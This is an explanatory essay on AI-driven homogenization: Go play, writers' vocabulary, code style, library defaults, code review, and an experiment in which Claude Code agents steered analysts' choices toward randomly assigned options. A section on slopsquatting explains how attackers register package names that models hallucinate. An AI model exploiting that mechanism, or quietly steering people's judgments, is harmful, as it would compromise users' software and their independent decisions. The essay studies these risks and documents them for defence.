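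Professionals usually lose to strong engines with a two-stone handicap. Morse says FineArt, a Chinese engine, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against them. The commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that without ten years of training with AI, even three stones would have been difficult for a human. Nobody can check his claim, because no champion from before AlphaGo played KataGo under these conditions. Shin Jin-seo said he wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

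The match provides little evidence about independence, which depends on what a person does when the AI is wrong. With an 18-point start, he could win while playing worse than KataGo overall, as he did in the third game. He also had no need to disagree with KataGo about who was ahead at the start, since it estimated his chance of winning at 99%. The games could still be used for a better test. Spectators who ran KataGo at home for much longer than 20 seconds a move found different moves in the second game. Where a longer search shows that KataGo chose badly, researchers could give the position to professionals without an engine and see whether those who study with KataGo most are also the most likely to repeat its mistake.

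## Writers, scientists and the spread of AI wording

Researchers can count how often Go professionals play the move that an engine marks as the best. Writers have no such answer to match, so researchers test whether people are coming to write like language models by comparing whole texts with one another or counting the words that the models favour.

### How researchers compare texts

The simplest way to compare two texts is to count the words they share. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" use five different words between them: *time*, *is*, *a*, *river* and *thief*. Counting each word in turn gives the lists (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1). *Cosine similarity* multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squares:

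similarity = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / (√4 × √4) = 3/4 = 0.75

Identical sentences score 1, and sentences with no words in common score 0. The river and thief sentences score 0.75 because they are built the same way, although their ideas differ. "Hours flow past like water" expresses nearly the same idea as "time is a river" but scores 0 against it.

To compare meanings, researchers replace the word counts with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the whole text. Developers train the network to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so it should connect flowing hours with a river. But an embedding also reflects a text's topic, length and tone. Two answers to the same question will have fairly similar embeddings even when their meanings differ, so a similarity score means little unless researchers know how similar the texts would have been anyway.

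Counting words is cruder, but it can show which words come from AI. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took up to 100,000 sentences per language from news published in 2020 and 2021, and gave the first half of each to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, to complete. He then compared a 12-word stretch of the model's ending with the same length of the original ending, and scored each word by

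ln[(M + ½) / (H + ½)]

where *M* is the number of the model's endings that contain the word and *H* the number of human endings that do. The halves prevent division by zero. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones, a ratio of about 314 and a score of 5.75.

### Why language models give similar answers

Language models often repeat themselves even when a question has many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 leading models, sending each request to each model 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, even though the settings allowed plenty of randomness. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and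 wealth, two models from the same family gave identical answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers lack a fair comparison. The original study compared them only with pairs of answers to different requests, which score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues picked out pairs from the original data that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but much of their apparent similarity comes from answering the same request.

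The critics also re-examined the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor involving time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weaving. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 2,150 of the original answers by metaphor, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The answers were still very repetitive, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may reflect how people write. The critics tried to collect human answers to check this, but left them out because they suspected language models had written most of them.

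*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. On most tests each chatbot did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's.

The exact causes are uncertain because companies keep their training methods private. One likely cause is that they train their models on much of the same text, including text that other models wrote. Another is a later stage of training that uses human ratings. People rate answers, a second program called a *reward model* learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each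 answer and found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less closely when several answers were about equally good. If a reward model scores one good metaphor much higher than another, the language model learns to keep using the first.

Because the models resemble one another, writers can't avoid homogenization just by using different ones. They can instead ask a model for something unusual. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such requests made answers more varied by embedding measures but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

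### Experiments with AI-assisted writers

An early experiment found that AI made individual stories better but more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. About a third wrote alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Readers who didn't know which stories had AI help rated those from the five-idea group 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness (how suitable and publishable a story was). The writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most.

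The researchers then measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points when one AI idea was available and by 0.72 when five were. The stories people wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points from least to most typical, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. Assisted stories were also about 5% closer to an AI idea than unassisted ones. However, the researchers compared each assisted story with the idea its writer had received and each unassisted story with a random idea on the same topic, so this difference mostly shows that people used what GPT-4 gave them.

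*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each participant wrote three short texts in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and a fourth asking their boss for leave. Some had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which often suggested pizza as the food and Christmas as the festival. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without the suggestions and 0.54 with them.

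The researchers report this as a Cohen's *d* of 0.44. This measure is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium. Texts by people from the same country also became more alike, with a *d* of 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans. To see which group had moved more toward the other, the researchers compared assisted writers from one country with unassisted writers from the other. The suggestions moved Indians toward the Americans' unassisted style (0.22) more than they moved Americans toward the Indians' (0.12). The study's significance tests overstate how certain these differences are, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent observations even though each text appears in dozens of pairs.

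On average, the autocomplete supplied 53% of the Indians' final text and 42% of the Americans'. Much of the increase in similarity may therefore come from comparing one passage by GPT-4o with another. The experiment shows that people defer to the AI by accepting suggestions that make their writing less distinctive. It does not show whether the Indian participants would later write a more American email on their own.

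De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of this kind. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average *d* of 0.334. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI-assisted work would show more similarity than a random score from the unassisted work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The effect is small, but it could add up when millions of people use similar models.

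The effect was strongest when people had to generate ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker on very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Professional work more often involves defined problems. Studies that compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common also found a small reduction in variety. Dolan reports preliminary signs, from only a few studies, that the similarity persists on later tasks done without AI.

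### AI words in journals and newspapers

Scientists' word choices changed abruptly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To estimate AI's influence on biomedical abstracts, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for *excess vocabulary*, words that appear more often than earlier years would predict. Suppose a word appeared in 10 of every 10,000 abstracts each year until 2022, and in 110 of every 10,000 in 2024. If AI caused the increase, it affected at least 100 of every 10,000 abstracts in 2024, or 1%, and probably more, since AI can edit an abstract without adding that word.

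The method can't identify which abstracts AI changed, or how. A scientist may have asked a chatbot to write the abstract, had it correct her English, or picked up AI-favoured words from other people's abstracts. Juzek reports that Kobak and colleagues found more of these words in papers by authors at universities in non-English-speaking countries. That would make sense if many authors use AI mainly to improve their English.

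Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* that "delve", a word early versions of ChatGPT used heavily, became more common in both abstracts and peer reviews soon after its release. Word counts would look much the same whether reviewers used a model to polish their wording or to form their opinion. Polishing still leaves the editor with independent judgments, but two reviewers who let the same model form their opinion of a paper are more likely to miss the same flaw.

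*AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (2026), a summary of *Nature* reporting in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles. After ChatGPT's release, authors published more, and their articles became more alike in both content and style. Similarity in content is more worrying than shared use of words like "delve", because it could mean that scientists are asking more similar questions. But other changes since 2022 could also have made articles more alike. The rush to study language models, for example, would do so even if nobody used a model to write.

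Juzek found a smaller change in newspapers than others have found in science. He took the 20 words GPT-4.1-mini most overused in each of 34 languages and compared how often they appeared in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. On average they became 15.1% more common, while words that the model and human writers used equally often became 4.5% less common. In English the increase was 25.5%. The models also overused words with similar meanings across languages, with verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" among the most overused in 24 of the 34.

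The favoured words became less common in eight languages, including Persian, where they fell by a third. Juzek suspects that the mix of websites in his collection may have changed, but he couldn't check because the collection doesn't record where each sentence came from. Such a change could also have inflated some of the increases. Even where journalists' language did change, AI may have written or edited some of the articles, so the study can't show that journalists now choose different words on their own.

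### What people say in conversation

Speech is a better test of habit than writing, because people in conversation rarely have time to consult a chatbot. The evidence from formal talks is still ambiguous, since academics often read from a script or notes that a chatbot may have helped to write. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine-learning conferences and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both. Yakura and colleagues found a similar pattern in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube.

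Yakura and colleagues therefore turned to podcasts. They kept only episodes with at least two speakers who took turns, then trained a program to recognise unscripted speech by its hesitations, repetitions and corrections. The program's labels matched those of human listeners about 90% of the time. The final collection had 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) and ran to April 2026.

The researchers also estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. They used a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. They chose the weights so that the average closely followed the use of "delve" before ChatGPT's release, and assumed it would have kept doing so without ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was 44% higher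 than this estimate. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was no increase in sports podcasts.

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly became less common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in various earlier months. Juzek says another study, which he co-wrote, also found AI-favoured words increasing in unscripted English.

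The speakers could still have been reading AI-written text, although the screening makes this unlikely for most of what they said. The program checked only about the middle 12 minutes of each episode, but the researchers counted an episode if the word appeared anywhere in it. A host who read out a ChatGPT-written introduction before an unscripted interview could therefore have added to the count. Researchers could test for this by leaving out the first and last few minutes of every episode, or by counting only words that guests say in reply to a question.

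An experiment by the same team avoids the problem. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". The participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

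This is carryover, and since the researchers chose the words at random, participants can't have been adopting them because they were better. The experiment shows that a chatbot can move people's unaided word choices toward its own. But the test came minutes after the game, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts, and people pick up words from human partners to a similar degree. The change in the podcasts lasted a year or more, though we can't tell which speakers used ChatGPT. Together, the podcasts and the experiment make it likely that some people now use ChatGPT's words out of habit, but podcast speakers may have learned them from colleagues or from reading AI-edited text.

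Differences between models could help settle this. Juzek found that GPT-4.1-mini's preferences matched those of Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) but matched those of Google's Gemini much less (0.46). If people who mainly use Gemini and people who mainly use ChatGPT each started to say their own model's preferred words, the models would be the likely cause.

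### Whether reasoning narrows too

Zhivar Sourati and colleagues argue that AI's influence goes well beyond vocabulary. The Brighter Side of News' *AI chatbots are standardizing how people speak, write, and think* summarises their 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They say the models reproduce the most common patterns in their training data and so overrepresent dominant languages and outlooks. Users accept suggestions that seem "good enough" instead of working out their own. Once enough people write and argue this way, it starts to look like the credible way to reason, and even people who never use a chatbot feel pressure to follow.

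Sourati and colleagues are especially concerned about step-by-step explanation, which developers encourage in models because it improves answers on many tasks. If people come to expect every argument to take this form, they may undervalue intuitive or abstract thinking, which sometimes works better. Sourati and colleagues also cite studies in which groups using language models came up with fewer and less creative ideas than groups that pooled their own thinking.

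The evidence for the first steps is fairly good, since models do give similar answers and people do accept them. The step from wording to reasoning has much less support. Someone who says "mug" instead of "cup" will still reach the same conclusions, and a scientist who writes "delve" may be as good as ever at finding a flaw in an experiment. Some studies provide better evidence by testing people's opinions or problem-solving after they stop using AI. Sourati and colleagues also acknowledge that some standardisation is useful, because it makes communication easier and can reduce prejudice against people who write in nonstandard dialects.

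Others expect cultures to resist. According to Science and Technology Daily, Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, points out that globalisation has reduced the number of languages while new small-scale cultures have kept appearing. The newspaper adds that people want to be distinctive, especially when they worry that others will mistake their words for a machine's, and that a growing number now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

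How well people resist AI's influence probably depends on what they gain by resisting. A novelist who sounds like everyone else may lose readers. Go professionals kept using the engines' corner patterns even though some found them tiring, presumably because they cared most about winning. A reviewer paid per finished case would have little reason to look for an unusual approach.

There is some evidence that people avoid AI words. "Delve" peaked in podcasts around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of Yakura and colleagues' data, it was 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business ones. By then the word had become famous as a sign of AI writing. But OpenAI's later models also removed "delve" when they edited text, so speakers may just have been following ChatGPT again. That seems less likely, because other words that ChatGPT avoids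 didn't become less common in speech.

But people can only avoid words they recognise as AI's. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention than "delve", and podcast speakers still use them more than they did before ChatGPT. Juzek cites research that found the same in scientific writing, where the best-known AI words may decline after people start discussing them while others keep spreading. If people have also picked up habits of reasoning from AI, those would be harder to recognise than words, and so harder to avoid.

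## Programmers, code assistants and shared vulnerabilities

Code records more of a person's decisions than a podcast does. It shows which tools a programmer chose and which dangers she guarded against. Millions of projects are public and dated, so researchers can compare code from before and after AI assistants spread.

An assistant could change that code in at least three ways. The most visible is style. A model tends to name a variable `max_length` where a hurried programmer would write `ml`. An assistant could also change which tools people use. A programmer used to an assistant's code might load NumPy, a large library for numerical work, to average five numbers, which Python can do by itself.

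Programmers could also come to accept security flaws in the code a model writes. Suppose a model writes a website's search function so that it pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor may be able to read or delete other people's records by typing part of a command. The code passes ordinary tests, and a programmer who has approved similar code fifty times may no longer see anything wrong with it.

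### Names in public code

Python programmers usually write function names in snake case, joining the words with underscores, as in `read_file`. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,074 public code repositories linked to scientific papers and found that the share of Python function names in snake case rose from 40.7% to 49.8% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

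Xu and colleagues had several models solve programming-contest problems to see how models tend to write code, and compared the solutions with people's entries from before 2020. The models' code used snake case more often and had longer names, so the repositories had moved toward the models' style. But some of these trends began before language models were common, and contest entries are a poor baseline because people write them in a hurry. They also didn't estimate how much of the code in the repositories AI had written.

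How much a model changes someone's style depends on how they use it. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved the Python problems from scratch, its code had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 with the human solution, compared with 0.85 when it revised the human solution.

Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, studied repositories in six programming languages. They described the names used in each repository with 27 numbers, such as average length and the share in snake case, and measured variety as the average distance between repositories created in the same quarter. Variety among Python repositories fell by about 20% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. It also fell overall in the other five languages, but the declines came at different times, and in TypeScript variety rose first.

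The researchers identified AI use by searching programmers' descriptions of their changes for five names: ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot and DeepSeek. This must miss much of the AI use, since only 4% of new Python repositories had a match in September 2025. Repositories with a match had longer function names, averaging 16.0 characters in Python against 13.7 in the rest. They also followed each language's naming convention more closely, with more snake case in Python and more camel case in Java. If assistants caused the difference, they seem to have strengthened each language's conventions rather than imposed one style everywhere.

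The fall in variety is homogenization, but Tamura and Tsugawa stress that they didn't show repositories moving toward the ones that mention AI tools. People still seem to influence one another, since in five of the six languages, repositories were more alike when their owners were more closely linked through shared projects.

Neither study separates the lines a model wrote from the lines a person wrote. A repository can look more like a model's work just because the model wrote more of it, even if its owner would still choose the same names as before when working alone. None of the studies described here follows the same programmers' unaided code over time, and a trial of programmers learning a new library with AI measured skill rather than style. In-person programming contests without assistants could provide a record of unaided code, much as tournaments provide a record of unaided play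 in chess.

### Default libraries and languages

The choice of a library matters more than the choice of a name, because everyone who later works on the project has to use that library. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks without saying which library to use. All eight used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The researchers had told the models to use some outside library, which could have inflated that number, but they found similar preferences when they changed the wording.

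They also point out that each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, although thousands are in wide use. The tasks may not have called for more, since the reference solutions used only 34.

The models' habits were clearer when the researchers asked each model 100 times for the initial code of a whole project. For a database project, every model used the library SQLAlchemy at least 99 times. The researchers also described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. The models still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for speed and safe handling of memory. Their recommendations when asked for advice only weakly predicted what they then used. A programmer who asks a model which language is best may therefore get code in a different language from the one it recommends.

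These models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have other defaults. Twist and colleagues did not study code written by people, so their results show which way assistants could push programmers, but not whether they have done so. Differences between the models could help test this. For a deep-learning project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the PyTorch library every time, while three of the other models always used TensorFlow. If two similar teams received different assistants and later made different choices in code they wrote by hand, the assistants would be a likely cause.

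### Invented packages

Programmers usually install libraries as *packages* from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes generate instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails. But almost anyone can register an unused name for free, so an attacker who learns the false name can upload malicious code under it. The next programmer who follows the model's instructions will then run that code. Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*.

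The attack works well only if the same false names recur. Suppose 1,000 programmers ask a model similar questions and 50 of them get a false name. If all 50 names are different, an attacker has to guess and register a separate name for each victim. If the model invents the same name every time, one registration can catch all 50, and one model's mistake becomes a weakness in 50 separate projects.

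For *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and reran each one ten times. The same name came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% in which it came back all ten times, and it never came back in 39%. Most false names were therefore not random errors. However, different models usually invented different names, and 81% of the distinct false names came from only one model each.

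The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested the idea with a harmless package. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that models kept telling people to install `huggingface-cli`, when the correct name was `huggingface[cli]`. Lanyado published his package under the false name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems download packages too, so the models probably misled fewer than 30,000 people.

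Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the measurement with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates of false names ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, about the same as those of the commercial models of 2024. The five models had 104 false names in common. These made up under 5% of the distinct false names but, by his counts, about 42% of all mentions of false names. Switching to another company's model would therefore give a programmer little protection against the most common ones. Churilov suggests that the models learned the shared names from the same tutorials and posts, which often call a package by an informal name. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by a single character.

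Attackers have registered few of these names so far. About 1% were registered within six months, at least one of them for a package containing malware, and some of the registrations may have come from researchers or defenders. But the models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

Programmers can come to share a vulnerability without their judgment moving toward the AI's, if many of them defer to the same suggestion once. The usual checks can miss invented packages. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell package names they had invented from real ones with over 75% accuracy, but *Names Can Hurt* (2026) warns that a checking model similar to the one that wrote the code is prone to inventing the same names. Looking up the name in the registry catches a package that doesn't exist, but not one that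 an attacker has since created under that name. A careful reviewer would also check who published the package, when, and how many people use it.

### Security flaws with and without an assistant

The first experiments on the security of code written with AI assistants date from 2022, and their results differ on how much harm the assistants did. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that participants with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues, in *Lost at C* (2022), had people write code in C, some with suggestions from an early OpenAI model. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), the group with suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs than the group without.

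The choice of tasks may explain much of the difference. Perry and colleagues used five tasks in three languages, all involving security, where a bad suggestion does the most damage. Both experiments tested what people accept while an assistant is present, so neither shows whether they would write less secure code without it. The overconfidence is the more worrying finding for code review, because someone who believes code is secure has less reason to look for flaws.

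Assistants have changed a great deal since then, but their code still contains flaws. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared over 500,000 code samples written by people and by three models. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive and had more high-risk vulnerabilities, while the human code had more problems that make code hard to maintain. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks, and newer and larger models did no better. It also cites an analysis of 7,703 public files attributed to AI, which found at least one recognised type of weakness in 12.1% of the Python files. The second figure may be lower because test tasks tend to involve known dangers, while many files in a real project do nothing that affects security.

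These results measure how often the AI is wrong, but a reviewer's value depends on how many of those mistakes she catches. If a model writes the same flawed pattern in thousands of projects, one attack may work against all of them, but security teams can also write one automatic scan that finds the pattern everywhere. The danger is greatest when nobody has yet recognised the pattern as a flaw.

### What reviewers catch

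In many software teams, a programmer submits each change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it before the team merges it into the main code. The colleague may well use the same AI assistant that wrote the change. If she has come to share its blind spots, she will miss the flaws it tends to introduce.

*Broken by Default* (2026) tested something similar with models as the reviewers. It took 89 pieces of AI-written code that had been formally proven to be vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review its security. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable and missed 19, so the chance that the reviewer was wrong, given that the writer was wrong, was 21%. Every sample was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the result suggests that models can often recognise vulnerabilities that they fail to avoid when writing code. An explicit request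 to look for flaws may help human reviewers in the same way.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human inspection of code, but concedes that a model reviewing code written by its own model family may miss the type of flaw it tends to produce. Its main remedy is to have several agents, potentially based on different models, review each change.

None of the studies described here tests whether human reviewers who use an assistant are worse at catching its typical flaws. Researchers could test this by giving regular users and non-users the same code to review without an assistant. They would plant some flaws typical of the assistant and others typical of people, without telling the reviewers who wrote what. If the regular users missed more of the assistant's flaws but were just as good at finding the others, their judgment would probably have converged with the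 assistant's. If they missed more of both, deskilling would be the more likely explanation.

### Reviewing more code than people can read

A reviewer can also miss a flaw because she never reads the code closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

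The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Among those a person reviewed, approvals without a comment rose from about 56% to 69%. The typical reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month while her approvals without a comment doubled. This looks like a limit on attention, although a reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to say. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

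Greater trust in AI code doesn't seem to explain the change. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the announcement, pull requests with the AI label received about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. They were no less likely to have a human reviewer. People seem to have read less closely because there was more to read and because the company sent more of it to automated review. In such a company, reviewers could miss more of the AI's mistakes even if their judgment hadn't changed.

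The evidence from open-source projects is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with a trace of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very productive people probably account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors whom the researchers class as operators of fleets of AI agents, but it was already only about 50% for this category in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use.

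*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. For pull requests written without AI, the pattern was reversed, as one would expect if reviewers look hardest at changes from people who don't know the project well.

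At the company He and colleagues studied, the thinner review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden rise in faults that break things, but much weaker evidence about security, because programmers undo a change only after someone notices that it is wrong. A vulnerability that the model wrote and the reviewer missed can stay in the code for years without causing visible trouble.

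## Data analysts who adopted an AI agent's random preferences

Somebody may eventually find a security flaw in code, but data analysts often choose between two reasonable options, and no later test can show that they picked the wrong one. If an AI agent steers those choices, a reviewer who looks for errors will find nothing. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how strongly an agent can steer them in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026). Anthropic's shorter account, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), describes the assumption they wanted to check, that the agent writes the code and gives advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

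### Five decisions about a farm programme

The researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Fifty worked with Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without an AI agent. According to IT Home's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), each acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative that subsidises a voluntary advice service for its members. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it, and it wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3–4%. The analysts received data on the farms and submitted an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

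To reach an estimate, the analysts had to make four choices. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's list of the options. The analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to the farm's running costs. They could assess the whole membership or only the farms that had enrolled. In the average, they could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more. Finally, they could compare farms using levels adjustment or difference-in-differences.

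The comparison method can substantially change the estimate. Suppose harvests rose from 103 tonnes to 107 on farms in the service, and from 100 to 102 on farms outside it. Levels adjustment compares the latest harvests after allowing for recorded differences, such as soil quality. If the adjustment changes nothing, farms in the service are 5 tonnes ahead, or about 5%. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed. Farms in the service gained 4 tonnes and the others gained 2, so the estimated effect is 2 tonnes, or about 2%. Only the first estimate passes the board's threshold.

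Levels adjustment works if the records capture everything that made the enrolled farms different, and difference-in-differences works if both groups would have grown equally without the service. The analyst has to judge which assumption is true, because the data can't fully settle it.

A coin flip set which option the analyst's agent would favour for each of these four decisions and for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. The researchers told the agents to make an honest case for the favoured option without distorting the data, and to drop that option if the evidence went against it.

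### Why the researchers used a coin flip

A weather forecaster or a Go professional may agree with a machine because both are right. Randomly assigning what the agent recommends rules out that explanation. Suppose 80% of analysts would choose difference-in-differences without advice. An agent that always recommended it would match 80% of them even if they all ignored it. If a coin flip decides whether the agent recommends difference-in-differences or levels adjustment, analysts who ignore it will match its recommendation 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, or 50% on average.

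The same calculation works no matter how popular an option is. The coin flip is unrelated to the farms or the analysts' training, so agreement well above 50% must come from the agent's influence. Yakura and colleagues also randomly chose which of two synonyms their chatbot would use, but in this study the participants were experts and the choices could change a policy.

### How often analysts followed the agent

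The analysts followed their agent in 86% of the analytical decisions, so they picked an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when it favoured the alternative. Herdağdelen and colleagues use this gap of 72 percentage points as their main estimate of the agent's influence. Assuming nobody reacted against the agent's advice, about 72% of the choices would have gone the other way if the agent had been randomly assigned the opposite preference. The analysts would have made the remaining 28% regardless, and half of those happened to match the agent's preference.

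Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that analysts followed the agent 92% of the time on how to measure productivity, 90% on weighting, 82% on the comparison method and 81% on which farms to cover. The highest and lowest rates differ by only five or six analysts, too few to tell which kinds of decision are most easily influenced.

Analysts who had already stated a preference dropped it in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, but in only 6% when it agreed with them, so few of the switches can be explained by people changing their minds anyway. The agent therefore influenced even analysts who already had an opinion, though some may not have held it very firmly.

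TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that an expert who follows a sound argument hasn't given up her independence. That is fair, since every option was defensible and the agents argued honestly. But if an analyst's agent had been randomly given the opposite preference, it would have argued just as honestly for the other choice, and she would probably have accepted that. She weighed the case for one option without hearing the best case for the other. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether analysts found the arguments convincing or just went along with them.

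People can also follow an AI when it is wrong. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. People who saw an AI's suggestions, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong, said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of that of people without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped. These people weren't experts working in their own field, so the result doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted bad advice. But it does suggest that people sometimes follow an AI's advice without having judged it to be sound.

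### The final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on what the analysts told the board. 54% of them recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when it favoured stopping. By then the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so the agent had less room to persuade them.

The evidence for any direct effect on the recommendation is weak. According to TecnoAndroid, the statistical test also counted recommendations to prolong the programme. A simple comparison gave a p-value of 0.037, so a result at least this strong would occur 3.7% of the time if the agent had no effect. The main analysis adjusted for differences between participants and estimated an effect of 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Both tests were one-tailed, so they counted only results in the expected direction.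 A two-tailed test would roughly double both p-values, putting the first above the cut-off too. Analysts also seemed 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but this too could be chance (p = 0.110).

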